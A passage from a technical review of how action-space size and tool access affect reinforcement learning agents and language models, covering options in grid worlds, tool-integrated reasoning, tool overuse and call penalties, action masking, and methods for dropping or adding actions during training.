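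In a version where the agent often jumps to a random square, the average option was necrotic in about 59% of states, regardless of how many options the agent had. But different options failed in different states, so the extra options served as backups for faulty sub-policies. The share of states in which every option was necrotic fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight, and the expected number of steps fell from 960 to 221. Even then, an agent that always chose the option it valued most would have picked a necrotic one in 43% of the states where it had a better one.

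That figure is a share of all states, so with eight options, the agent failed far more often because it chose badly among them than because it had no good option.

Once exploration had fixed the sub-policies, the agent no longer needed backup options. In the version with random jumps, going from one option to eight raised the share of states in which the average option was necrotic by 21 percentage points and added about 135 steps to the journey. Liu and Jing's explanation is that the agent has to train eight sub-policies on the same amount of experience as one, and also learn which to use.

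With the original reward, which the agent gets only at the goal, the pattern was less clear. Liu and Jing trained each agent without exploration for 500 episodes, then continued training from that point both with and without exploration. The results are averages over five versions of the grid.

| Options | Steps to goal, no exploration | Steps to goal, exploration from episode 500 |
|---|---|---|
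| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 |

With exploration, one option was again enough, and agents with more options did slightly worse. Performance didn't fall steadily as options were added, though, because the agent with eight options did better than those with two or four. With eight options, exploration made the result about four steps worse, probably because there was little left to improve.

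The rise from 36.5 to 85.0 steps in the other task is good evidence that extra sub-policies can make performance worse, but it is little evidence about extended actions, because every option in that comparison lasted one step. The agents also still had a 10% chance of picking an option at random during testing, which can't hurt an agent with only one option. These random picks probably explain only a small part of the rise, since nine choices in ten were unaffected. Longer training might also have narrowed the gap.

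Training time and shared learning may explain why copied options did no harm in the dungeon games. Those agents trained for far longer than the ones in Liu and Jing's grid, and all their options shared one neural network, so experience with one copy could improve the others. In the grid, each option had its own table, so the agent had to learn each one separately.

Liu and Jing also tested neural-network agents in two continuous versions of the four rooms, measuring steps during training. The effect of adding options depended on how the agents explored. For agents trained with an entropy bonus, going from one option to eight increased the average number of steps from 207 to 260 in one version and from 156 to 221 in the other. Extra options helped agents that made occasional random moves, but much less than they helped agents with no added exploration.

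## What language models gain and lose when trained with tools

Like a well-chosen option, a tool call can replace many small decisions with one. To check a condition for every number up to 10 million, a language model working in text has to write out 10 million checks, but with a Python tool it can write a loop of a few dozen tokens. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) bases much of its case for tools on this difference.

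### What a model can do only with a tool

Lin and Xu start from the same limit as the work on coverage, which is that reinforcement learning can't teach a model a solution it practically never writes. They therefore count a solution as within a model's reach only if the model's probability of writing it is above some threshold ε.

They then imagine a problem whose answer is the output of a random function, which turns each input into an unpredictable string of m bits. A model with a tool that computes the function gets the string in one call. A model without the tool has to guess, and is right with probability 2^−m, or about one in a million for 20 bits. Some solutions can therefore be found reliably only with the tool.

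Their theorem also includes the claim that the model with the tool keeps every solution it could reach before, because it can always answer without calling the tool. This is the superset argument again, and the proof has a similar gap. It shows that each text-only solution still has a probability above zero, but not that the probability is above the threshold ε. Suppose a model solves a problem in text in 2% of its attempts, and ε is 1%. If the model starts calling a tool in nine attempts out of ten, and the calls don't help, the text solution's probability may drop to 0.2%, which no longer counts as reachable.

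A second theorem shows that for any limit on the tokens a model can use for its reasoning, its tool calls and their results, some problems are so large that a program fits within the limit but a written-out calculation doesn't. Lin and Xu extend the argument informally to search engines, which return facts the model would otherwise have to guess, and to external memory that holds more than the model's context.

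The experiments used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 10,000 maths problems with Python as a tool. The table compares the trained model with the original working in text.

| Benchmark | Solved in one attempt, text → Python | Solved at least once in 256 attempts, text → Python |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% → 78.3% | 90.0% → 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% → 68.4% | 86.7% → 96.7% |
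| Omni-MATH, 512 hard problems | 35.9% → 51.3% | 68.4% → 82.0% |

On 15.4% of all Omni-MATH problems, the model with Python succeeded and the text model failed in all 256 attempts. On 1.8%, only the text model succeeded. The model with Python also did about 9% better over 256 attempts on the problems that another language model had rated least suited to computation. In one geometry problem, it derived an equation in text and then used Python to test all 10,000 combinations of two whole numbers.

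Only the model with Python had been through reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Python. This matters most for single attempts, which text-only training also improves. It matters less for 256 attempts, where earlier work that Lin and Xu cite found that text-only training adds little and can even reduce the number of problems solved.

### The same training with and without a calculator

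*Learning to Use Tools*, the paper on the number puzzle Countdown, comes closer to a matched comparison. It trained one version of a model with a calculator and one without, using the same settings and 100 steps of reinforcement learning, then tested both on 1,024 new puzzles.

| | No calculator | Calculator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning, one attempt | 26.4% | 35.8% | +9.4 |
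| After 100 steps, one attempt | 50.6% | 56.6% | +6.0 |
| After 100 steps, best of 16 attempts | 66.6% | 74.0% | +7.4 |

The calculator helped throughout, but reinforcement learning narrowed its advantage on single attempts. The paper's headline figure of about ten points compares 200 training steps with the calculator to 100 without it. Even when both models trained for 100 steps, the calculator model had more training time, at 9.2 hours compared with 5.7 for the text-only model. The text-only model could have trained for about 160 steps in 9.2 hours.

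The two versions also started from different example solutions. The researchers corrected arithmetic errors in the original examples to build the calculator ones, so better examples may explain part of the gain. The training algorithm made at least as much difference as the tool. Switching the calculator version to DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail, raised its single-attempt accuracy from 56.6% to 66.0%.

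A tool can raise a model's average score without helping on every problem. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with multi-turn GRPO to use Python did better than its text-only counterpart on hard competition problems and worse on school-level ones.

### Separating gain from harm

Testing the same model on the same tasks with and without access to a tool can show both gains and losses. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* sorts the tasks whose outcome changes into four groups, based on whether the model succeeded without the tool and whether it called the tool when it was available.

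Take 1,000 tasks, of which the model solves 700 without the tool:

| | Called the tool | Had the tool but didn't call it |
|---|---|---|
| Failures rescued | 60 | 10 |
| Successes broken | 45 | 20 |

With the tool available, the model solves 700 + 60 + 10 − 45 − 20 = 705 tasks. The net gain is 5, but 135 outcomes changed. A model that kept all the rescues and avoided all the breakages would solve 770, so in this example a developer could gain much more by reducing harm than the net figure suggests.

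Each of the four numbers depends on the size of the group, how often the model calls the tool and how often the outcome then changes. The 60 rescues could come from 300 failures if the model calls the tool on 200 of them and succeeds on 30% of those. If rescues later drop to 40, the model may have fewer failures left to rescue, call the tool less often or use it less well.

Some of the changes may be unrelated to what the tool does. A model that samples its answers will get different tasks right from one run to the next. The researchers limited this variation by always taking the most probable token, but almost any addition to a prompt can change a borderline answer. Adding irrelevant text of the same length as the tool's description would show how many of the changes happen for this reason.

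### What training changed in two vision models

The researchers used this method to follow two vision-language models through training. Both could crop an image and zoom in on the result. Qwen2.5-VL, with 7 billion parameters, had not previously been trained with this tool, while Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion, had. The researchers trained both models with GRPO on about 15,000 questions, rewarding only correct final answers. They tested each model on six benchmarks, with and without the tool, at 21 checkpoints, including the starting model.

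| | Qwen2.5-VL, before → after | Qwen3-VL, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 48.4% → 63.4% | 53.0% → 69.3% |
| Accuracy with the tool | 41.9% → 65.4% | 61.2% → 74.2% |
| Calls on failures that led to a rescue | 9.7% → 13.2% | 41.1% → 36.6% |
| Calls on successes that broke them | 39.8% → 4.4% | 15.7% → 6.8% |

Most of the improvement in accuracy would have shown up without the tool. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose by about 23 points with the tool and by 15 without it. The other 8 points came from the tool's effect changing from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of 2. For Qwen3-VL, the tool's advantage shrank from 8 points to 5 because the model's accuracy rose more without the tool than with it.

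Training reduced the harm from tool calls. On questions that Qwen2.5-VL could solve without the tool, it got the answer wrong after 40% of its calls at the start of training and 4% by the end. The rescue rates changed little, and their margins of error before and after training overlap.

The rescue rate might stay flat despite real progress, because the easiest failures disappear first and leave harder ones behind. The researchers therefore also measured the rate on the fixed set of questions that each model had failed at the start. Calls led to correct answers on these questions more often as training went on, but largely on those that the model had meanwhile learned to solve without the tool. The rate improved little on questions that the model still failed without the tool.

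Qwen2.5-VL made no tool call on 271 of the 370 questions it kept failing. The researchers examined 100 of those 271 and judged that it should have called the tool on 82. They also examined the 99 questions on which it did call the tool. On 52 it cropped the wrong area, on 37 it found the right area but still answered wrongly, and on 10 the target was too small or unclear even after zooming in. Calling the tool more often would therefore still leave many of these questions unsolved.

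A bonus for correct answers that used the tool didn't change this pattern. It made Qwen2.5-VL call the tool more often, which increased both rescues and breakages. Its effect on Qwen3-VL was small.

Training with the tool also made little difference to how well the models worked without it. When the researchers repeated the training without the tool, tool-free accuracy ended within one point of the original result for both models. Kim and colleagues had cited a gap of 1.1 points as one reason to think that early zooming helps a model learn to answer directly. The newer experiments weaken that evidence. Their runs with and without the tool differed by almost 2 points at the average checkpoint, so a 1.1-point gap could easily be due to chance.

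Training can similarly reduce the harm that tools do to text models. *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on the school-level problems of GSM8K. The model solved 90.2% using text alone, but only 64.6% when a prompt told it how to use tools. After training with tools and GRPO, it solved 90.8%, so training removed the harm but added almost nothing on these easy problems. Such training partly teaches models how to make valid calls. In *MEDVISTAGYM* (2026), a training environment for medical image tools, the accuracy of a model's tool calls was 24.2% without tool training and 99.0% with it.

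The low rescue rates may be specific to cropping. A crop only gives a closer view of an image the model already has, while Python can carry out calculations the model can't do in text. The vision results therefore don't contradict the gains Lin and Xu found on hard maths problems.

### Harm from a tool the model doesn't use

In the worked example, 20 tasks went wrong even though the model never called the tool. The only difference was that its prompt described the tool. To measure this effect, the researchers gave the two vision models the description but blocked the tool, before the new training. Average accuracy dropped from 48.4% to 42.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 53.0% to 40.0% for Qwen3-VL.

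For Qwen2.5-VL, the description seems to account for nearly all of the initial harm, since the model scored about 42% whether or not the tool worked. The larger drop for Qwen3-VL is harder to interpret because this model had already learned to rely on zooming, which it couldn't do when the tool was blocked. On VStar, a test of finding small details, its accuracy was 82.7% without the description, 57.1% with the description but the tool blocked, and 90.1% with the tool working. When Qwen3-VL could use the tool, breakages without a call affected only about 1% of questions.

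Reinforcement learning reduced this kind of harm in Qwen2.5-VL, but it also reduced the number of failures that the model corrected without calling the tool. Apparently, the tool's description came to influence answers less when the model didn't use the tool. A developer who adds a tool to a finished model skips this training, so the losses at the start of training are a better guide to that case than the losses at the end.

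### Needless calls

Calling a tool unnecessarily takes time and money, and can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) call this tool overuse in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*. They had 16 models answer each GSM8K problem eight times using only text, and classed a problem as easy for a model if at least half of that model's answers were correct. They then gave the models Python and let them decide when to use it.

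| Group of models | Easy problems, text → Python | Calls per easy problem | Hard problems, text → Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models, such as GPT-5.2 | 93.2% → 86.4% | 0.53 | 16.4% → 46.0% |
| Models trained to use tools by reinforcement learning | 93.2% → 89.9% | 1.42 | 18.3% → 29.1% |
| Other open models | 95.8% → 81.3% | 0.86 | 14.1% → 15.6% |

With Python, every group did worse on easy problems and better on hard ones, on average. The models trained by reinforcement learning made 65% more Python calls on easy problems than the other open models, but lost less accuracy. This again suggests that training makes calls less harmful but not less frequent.

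Zeng and colleagues exaggerated both effects by using the same eight text answers to sort the problems into easy and hard and to measure accuracy on them. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving every problem, with or without Python. By luck, it will get at least four of the eight answers right on some problems, which will be classed as easy. It will average 61% on those and 31% on the rest. With Python, it will score about 50% on both groups, so a tool with no effect will seem to lower accuracy by 11 points on easy problems and raise it by 19 on hard ones. Measuring text accuracy on a fresh set of answers would avoid this bias.

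The bias is smaller when a model solves nearly all the easy problems, as most of these models did. It can't explain the worst result, Llama 3.2 3B's drop from 88.6% to 39.4%. Zeng and colleagues also ran a more careful test, with 1,024 text answers to each problem. Python helped Qwen3-8B most on problems that the model solved in text 20% to 40% of the time, and tended to hurt on those it solved more than about 80% of the time. On problems that it almost always solved, the model still made 2.2 calls on average.

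Models also call tools that have nothing to do with the task. In a test where none of the tools offered were relevant, the leading models still called one about 20% of the time, and open models 37.5%.

Zeng and colleagues give two explanations. One is that models underestimate what they can do in text. The number of calls hardly depended on how reliably a model could solve a problem without them, and on problems that it almost never solved, Qwen3-8B often made no call at all. The other explanation is that a reward for correct answers alone treats calls as free. In their analysis, a call is worth making if:

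P(correct with the tool) − P(correct without it) > (λ/R)·(extra cost of the call)

Here R is the reward for a correct answer and λ is the weight given to cost. If λ is zero, a tool call is justified even if it raises the chance of success by only 0.01 points. Consistent with this, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per competition problem during reinforcement learning.

The lack of a penalty for tool calls can explain why a model makes unnecessary ones, but not why it becomes less accurate. A model that maximised correct answers would never make a call that lowered its chance of success, so the losses on easy problems must come from poor judgement about when to call. A likely reason is that training on hard problems, where Python often helps, creates a habit that carries over to easy ones. This kind of reward reinforces whatever works better on the training problems, whether or not it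 involves a tool, and it made Kim and colleagues' model nearly stop zooming.

SimpleTIR-7B, one of the models trained by reinforcement learning, didn't follow the pattern. With access to Python, it gained 7 points on easy problems, even though it made 1.2 calls per problem. Its training had filtered out attempts containing turns that achieved nothing. Frequent calls don't necessarily lower accuracy if the model has learned to make them well.

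### Teaching a model when not to call

The obvious remedy is to penalize each tool call. Zeng and colleagues continued training two models while reducing the reward for each correct answer by 0.05 per tool call.

| Model and test | Accuracy, no charge → charge | Calls per problem, no charge → charge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 92.3% → 92.4% | 2.2 → 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 40.0% → 35.8% | 4.5 → 2.3 |
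| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | 23.3% → 24.2% | 8.6 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, GSM8K | 94.1% → 94.9% | 0.5 → 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2024 | 56.9% → 59.2% | 3.2 → 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2025 | 54.7% → 53.3% | 4.1 → 1.7 |

The penalty on tool calls removed most calls on GSM8K without reducing accuracy. The AIME results were mixed, and each of those tests has only 30 problems, so they can't rule out a modest loss of accuracy on hard problems.

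Zeng and colleagues also tried preference training, in which a model learns to favour one response in a pair over the other. Both responses were correct, but the preferred one used few or no tool calls. After this training, ReTool-32B's score on GSM8K rose from 87.3% to 94.2%, and its tool calls fell from 2.5 to 0.5 per problem.

The penalty in the first experiment applied only to models that had already learned to use Python. Chen and colleagues warn that a strong penalty early in training can teach a model to avoid tools altogether. Suppose a model new to a tool succeeds in 32% of its attempts with it and 30% without it, and each call reduces the reward by 0.05. Attempts with the tool earn an average of at most 0.27, against 0.30 without it, so training makes the model call the tool less often. With practice, the model might have reached 50% with the tool, easily enough to outweigh the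 penalty, but it stops practising before it gets there. The penalty has the same effect as the early failures that make "dig" look useless in the grid world.

GRPO can turn a small penalty into a strong one, because it divides by the spread of rewards within the group. If all eight attempts at a problem are correct, and four of them lose 0.05 for making one tool call, the rewards are 1 and 0.95. After normalisation, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four attempts had been right and four wrong. Lin and Xu ran into this problem when they gave a bonus for calling Python early, and the training reward collapsed. They solved it by adding the bonus after normalisation and capping it, so that every correct attempt kept a positive advantage. The model then made its first call after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and made 3.3 calls per problem instead of 1.3, but its accuracy hardly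 changed.

Chen and colleagues designed their method, EAPO, so that the penalty depends on how hard the question is for the model. Of 16 attempts at each question, at least two must do without tools, which shows whether the model needs them. The reward for each attempt is then multiplied by:

d + (1 − d)·e^(−β·(c − c_min))

Here d is the share of attempts that fail, c is the number of calls in this attempt, c_min is the fewest calls in any correct attempt, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Attempts without calls keep their full reward. With β = 1, a correct attempt that makes two more calls than necessary keeps 24% of its reward if 14 of the 16 attempts succeed, but 89% if only two succeed. The penalty is therefore weak early in training, when most attempts fail. In the experiments, different values of β made little difference for roughly the first 25 steps, but very large values lowered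 accuracy later.

As written, the formula has the side effect of punishing badly formatted attempts less when they contain extra calls, because the same multiplier shrinks their −1 penalty.

Across nine benchmarks of maths and factual questions, EAPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 54.2 with GRPO to 58.2. Tool calls fell only on the factual questions, from an average of 2.87 to 2.08. On maths problems the model made about one call each with either method (0.96 with GRPO and 0.99 with EAPO), and it made 1.01 per problem even on GSM8K, where the maths is easy. EAPO therefore hardly taught the model to avoid tools on easy maths. This may be because the tool-free attempts came from prompts that prohibited tools. The model may have learned to work without tools when told to, rather than to decline them when they are available.

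EAPO's higher scores come only partly from fewer needless tool calls. EAPO also weights each token in training according to the model's confidence. Removing this weighting lowered accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 90.0% to 86.6%, and removing the adjustment for tool calls lowered it to 87.6%.

### More tools during training

Most of these experiments compare one or two tools with none. They don't isolate how the number of tools affects performance after training. That would require retraining the same model on the same tasks with tool sets of different sizes, and varying the useful, duplicate and irrelevant tools separately. Feng and colleagues found that rewards during training were lower and more variable on tasks that listed more tools, but those tasks may also have been harder in other ways.

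Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, trained an agent to diagnose chest X-rays using several specialised models as tools, each of which makes different mistakes. As they added tools, the share of cases that at least one tool got right rose steadily, so the best achievable policy kept improving. But the agent's own performance improved less with each addition. All these tools answer the same question, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of adding a tool for an unrelated job.

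Irrelevant tools can be useful in training. *ASTRA* (2026) trained agents with the same reinforcement learning settings and varied only the tools on offer. Agents that saw only the tools they needed did worst. Adding five to nine random tools from other fields improved performance, and a mixture that included tools similar to the right ones worked best. This is probably because an agent can't learn to reject tools if it needs every tool it sees. The benefit depends on the agent later being offered tools it doesn't need.

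In *MLToolBench* (2026), agents build machine-learning models with the help of diagnostic tools. Hiding a random 20% of these tools in each training attempt lowered an 8-billion-parameter agent's success rate on familiar kinds of task from 52.4% to 50%, and a 35-billion-parameter agent's from 69.2% to 58%. Both agents had all the tools during testing. In both papers, agents did better when they trained with more tools, but each paper compares only a few settings, so neither shows at what point adding tools would start to make agents worse.

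## Restricting and widening the action space during training

A developer can limit the actions available to an agent in some states or early in training. Some methods remove actions that seem useless, while others add actions gradually or make the agent try them. Removing actions makes learning easier, but the agent can lose an action it needs.

### Masking invalid actions

An action mask sets the probability of some actions to zero in a given state. The simplest use is to block actions that the rules forbid, such as buying an item without enough gold. Trying a forbidden action does nothing, so masking it doesn't make the best achievable policy worse, provided the agent can still choose to wait.

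*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) shows how masking invalid actions changes the policy gradient. Suppose four actions each have a probability of 25%, and the agent samples the first and earns a reward of 1. The gradient is +0.75 for that action's preference and −0.25 for each of the others. If the third action is invalid, the mask replaces its preference with a huge negative number before the softmax. The remaining actions now have a probability of one third each, and the same sample and reward give a gradient of +0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. The agent never samples the invalid action, and that action's preference never changes. The paper proves that this is still a correct policy gradient for the masked policy.

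The usual alternative to masking invalid actions is to let the agent try them and subtract a penalty from its reward each time. Huang and Ontañón compared the two methods in a small strategy game, where a PPO agent harvests resources and returns them to its base. Each action names the square of the unit that should act. Usually only two units can act, so a random choice of square is valid 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map and 0.35% of the time on a 24×24 map. The mask ruled out invalid squares but not every other kind of invalid command. The table shows average returns over four training runs, with the penalty method represented by the best of four penalties between 0 and 1.

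| Map | Penalty | Mask | Mask in training, then removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10×10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16×16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24×24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

Without a mask, agents earned almost nothing on the three larger maps. The penalty was also hard to set. On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 worked perfectly, but with a penalty of 1 the agent earned nothing, probably because it learned to avoid acting at all. With the mask, the largest map took only about twice as long to learn as the smallest, although it had 36 times as many squares.

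The last column shows the results after Huang and Ontañón removed the mask. On the 16×16 map, the agent chose an invalid square about 165 times per episode, out of at most 200 steps. The gradient for invalid actions had been zero during training, so the network never learned to avoid them. An agent trained with a mask therefore still needs it after training.

Training without a mask can also do subtler damage by suppressing actions the agent will need later. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann et al., 2026) describes how this happens. An action may be invalid in every state the agent visits early in training but necessary in later ones. Updates that make the action less likely in the early states also change network parameters shared with the later states, so the action can become less likely there too. For softmax policies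 with shared features, Zabounidis and colleagues prove an exponentially shrinking upper limit on the action's probability in such an unvisited state.

Suppose an agent has to walk down a long corridor and then unlock a door. If each of 50 updates in the corridor lowers the preference for "unlock" by 0.1 relative to the other actions, and the change carries over fully to the door, the probability of unlocking falls from 20% to 0.17% before the agent first reaches the door. An entropy bonus can keep the probability higher, but it makes learning less efficient. A mask avoids this trade-off because it keeps failed attempts to unlock out of the training data.

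### Learning which actions to drop

To build a mask, somebody must know which actions are invalid in which states. Zahavy and others proposed learning this in *Learn What Not to Learn* (2018), but according to *Where to Intervene*, their method depends on an explicit signal from the environment that an action should be eliminated. *Where to Intervene* offers a way to find useless actions without such a signal.

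The paper tests the method on simulated robots, whose actions consist of several numbers, one for each control. The experiments add 20 or 50 controls that do nothing. At each step, the policy draws a value for every control, then a second set of values that the agent doesn't use. The second set follows the same distribution as the first but can't affect what happens. A regression is then fitted to predict the reward and the next state from both sets. If a control's real values predict the outcome no better than its unused ones, the control probably does nothing, and a mask removes it for the rest of training. The method aims to keep useless controls to about 10% of those it selects.

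This selection used the first 4,000 steps of experience and took under 20 seconds. The table shows the final reward with 50 useless controls, averaged over ten runs.

| Robot and algorithm | Real controls only | All controls | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO | 568 | 152 | 572 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 2,131 | 620 | 1,932 |
| Hopper, PPO | 1,737 | 703 | 1,711 |
| Ant, SAC | 818 | −208 | 732 |
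| HalfCheetah, SAC | 6,640 | 4,748 | 6,874 |
| Hopper, SAC | 2,511 | 138 | 2,424 |

Selection recovered nearly all of the lost performance and kept every real control in all six cases. The selective PPO agent still performed better when training lasted four times as long, and larger networks did not eliminate the difference. The harm was at least partly reversible, since performance improved markedly when the researchers made the selection after training agents on all the controls for half the run.

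Controls with no effect are the easiest to detect. Duplicates do have an effect, so this method would keep them. The researchers also warn that the method could overlook an essential action whose effect is weak. In the grid world, for example, a selection based on early experience could easily drop "dig", because an agent acting at random rarely benefits from it. The method selects actions only once, so the agent could never get "dig" back.

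Whether an action is useless also depends on the reward. In a sepsis simulation with 30 possible treatments, the reward depended largely on a score of organ failure. The method correctly selected intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure, and it left out beta-blockers, which can affect the patient but not that score. A real patient with sepsis may also have a heart condition that requires beta-blockers. If the reward is only a proxy for the real goal, selecting actions by their effect on the reward can remove an action that the goal requires.

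### Keeping a representative few

Many actions in a large set are useful but nearly interchangeable, such as slightly different levels of force. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* proposes choosing a few to represent the rest across a family of related tasks. The developer samples tasks from the family, solves each one with the full action set, and keeps the best action for each state. The resulting subset will almost certainly include actions that are best in many tasks and will probably omit those that are rarely best.

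In the cart-pushing test, the tasks differed in gravity and in the mass and length of a pole the agent had to balance on the cart. K was at most 20, so the subset that nearly matched the full set's reward contained no more than 20 of the 501 force levels in any state.

The subset works less well for unusual tasks. One example in the paper has two kinds of task, and the best action in each state is reversed between them. If 90% of tasks are of the first kind and the developer samples five, there is a 59% chance that all five are of the first kind. The subset then contains none of the actions needed for the second kind, and on those tasks the return from one state falls from 6 to 1.33. Averaged over all tasks in the family and all possible samples, the loss is only about 0.28, so a developer who looks only at the average could miss a severe failure on the rarer tasks.

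Small losses can also add up over an episode. The paper shows that the total loss is at most the largest loss in any single state divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, an agent that loses 0.01 at every step because of the subset can lose up to 1 in total.

The main drawback is that the developer must first solve the sampled tasks with the full action set, which is what the subset is supposed to avoid. The method therefore saves effort only if many similar tasks follow.

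### Starting small and adding actions

A restriction can also be temporary. Kanervisto and colleagues recommended starting with the necessary actions and adding others once the agent can learn. In *Growing Action Spaces* (2020), Farquhar and others gradually enlarged the action space to speed up exploration.

The agent doesn't have to learn about the new actions from nothing. If each new action is a refinement of an old one, its value can start from the old action's value:

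Q_large(s,a) = Q_small(s, parent of a) + Δ(s,a)

The correction Δ starts at zero, and the agent learns it from experience. Suppose a driving agent has learned that in some state "left" is worth 0.6 and "straight" 0.9. A new action, "half left", starts with the value of "left", 0.6. If the agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^(q/0.2), it will try "half left" about 20 times as often as if its value had started at 0. The agent can also keep learning from its earlier experience, because "left" still does what it did before. Because the new values are copies of old ones, the highest estimate in each state stays the same, so enlarging the action space doesn't immediately add to overestimation.

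The timing of added actions can matter a great deal. The doorway options that Jong and colleagues tested did serious harm when agents had them from the start of training, but not when agents received them later. A small starting set helps only if the agent can earn rewards with it. In Doom's harder scenarios, agents with the smallest set of buttons did worst, so an agent that started with that set would have lost time. When actions are added late, a policy-gradient agent may rarely try them if its policy already strongly favours the old ones.

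### Making the agent try a new action

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language*, address this difficulty in language models. They added actions outside the vocabulary, including one that opens a calculator, so the model doesn't have to write its calculator calls as text. While the calculator is open, the model can choose only calculator buttons, and pressing "=" returns it to ordinary text. The model has more actions overall but far fewer to choose from while calculating.

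Each new action has a short description, such as "calculate", and starts with that word's network weights. The model is therefore about as likely at first to open the calculator as it would have been to write "calculate". This is the same idea as copying a value from an old action, except that the similarity comes from language.

Even so, the model may rarely open the calculator when it needs to, so Yue and colleagues generate a second attempt for each ordinary one. The second attempt is identical to the first up to some point, then opens the calculator. They favour points where the model was already fairly likely to write "calculate". If every ordinary attempt at the problem failed, the model learns from the second attempts, and the advantage of each is its reward minus that of the original. Otherwise, training proceeds as in GRPO.

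These forced attempts provide a learning signal where GRPO has none. If four ordinary attempts all earn 0 and one of the four forced attempts earns 1, the successful attempt gets an advantage of +1, and the agent becomes more likely to open the calculator at that point. This method requires a second attempt for every ordinary one.

The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on four calculator tasks together, including Countdown and a version of GSM8K with much larger numbers.

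| Calculator calls and training | Countdown | GSM8K, large numbers | All four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, GRPO | 49.2% | 30.4% | 59.8% |
| Text, forced attempts | 38.3% | 46.8% | 59.5% |
| Separate actions, forced attempts | 75.2% | 48.5% | 71.7% |

The full method did much better overall, but forcing calls alone did not help. When the model called the calculator through text, forced attempts raised accuracy on the GSM8K problems by 16 points and lowered it by 11 on Countdown, where the model began entering numbers that were not in the puzzle. It never did this with GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

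Forced attempts did better in other experiments on Countdown alone, where they raised accuracy from 58.2% to 67.2% with text calls and from 75.1% to 80.1% with separate actions. Switching from text calls to separate actions under GRPO raised accuracy more, by 17 points. How an added action fits into the model's other choices can therefore matter more than how often training makes the model try it.

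Forced attempts also require someone to choose which action to encourage. Yue and colleagues knew that a calculator would help with arithmetic. If a developer forced calls to a useless tool, the second attempts would rarely succeed where the originals had failed, so the model would learn little from them, but they would still waste computation.

### Why removing wrong choices can backfire

Restricting the action space makes learning easier by preventing some mistakes, but it also keeps the agent from learning to avoid them. The agent that Huang and Ontañón trained with a mask repeatedly chose invalid squares once the mask was removed. A language-model agent that trains only with the tools it needs may have a similar problem when it is later given more tools.

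*ASTRA* shows how a developer can choose irrelevant tools to add during training. Its agents did worst when they trained with only the tools a task required. The researchers compared the descriptions of all their tools and sorted the irrelevant ones into three bands by their similarity to the required tools. Adding some from each band worked best. The agent learns to read descriptions closely when it has to reject similar tools, since very different ones are easy to reject.

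The researchers merged tools that did the same job, such as separate weather tools for different cities, to keep the action space from growing. They also left out irrelevant tools from the same field as the required ones, because near-duplicates could destabilise training and an agent gains nothing by learning to reject a tool that would have worked just as well.

Their reward also gave the agent a reason to be selective. If a task has n parts, and the agent solves m of them with c tool calls, the reward is approximately:

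2m/(n + c)

Solving all four parts of a task with four calls earns a reward of 1, while two extra calls lower the reward to 0.8. When the researchers rewarded only the share of parts solved, the agent made more and more calls until training collapsed. When they rewarded only parts solved per call, the agent made too few calls, and training collapsed again. Irrelevant tools might therefore be less useful in training if the reward ignores wasted calls.

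In the robot experiments, by contrast, removing irrelevant controls helped a great deal. One difference is that a robot's policy started with no information about its controls, so it had to learn from experience that 50 of them did nothing. The *ASTRA* agents could read what each tool was for, and they had already trained on about 55,000 example conversations with tool calls. They could reject most irrelevant tools without trying them, so each one added little training time.

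The tests also differed. The selective robots kept their mask to the end, so they never had to ignore a useless control. A deployed language model often has tools that don't suit the request, and sometimes it has none that do. One of *ASTRA*'s benchmarks includes tasks where a necessary function is missing. The original 14-billion-parameter model scored 39.5% on these. After supervised training on the example conversations, all of which involved tool calls, it scored 25.5%, although its overall score on the benchmark rose. Reinforcement learning with irrelevant tools then raised the score to 56.0%. The 32-billion-parameter model's score fell from 52.5% to 40.0%, then rose to 65.5%. The reinforcement learning changed more than the list of tools, so the irrelevant tools may not account for the whole gain. But the drop after supervised training suggests that practice in calling tools can weaken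 a model's ability to recognise when no tool fits.

The effect of extra actions also depends on how long the agent trains. In the dungeon games, agents with unrelated options learned more slowly but eventually caught up. If training had stopped early, the delay would have looked like a lasting loss. When training is long enough, a developer can accept some delay in return for an agent that can handle more tools.

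A developer might get both benefits by widening the action space partway through training. The agent would first train with only the tools it needs, perhaps with forced attempts at any it neglects, and the developer would then add irrelevant tools. Tool dropout, by contrast, hides the tools the agent uses most to make it try others. To find out whether the order matters, researchers could give three copies of a model the same amount of training: one with only the necessary tools, one with irrelevant tools throughout, and one with irrelevant tools only in the second half. They would need to test all three both with and without irrelevant tools, because a test with only the necessary tools would favour the copy that never had to learn to ignore irrelevant ones.

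## Giving more tools to an agent already trained

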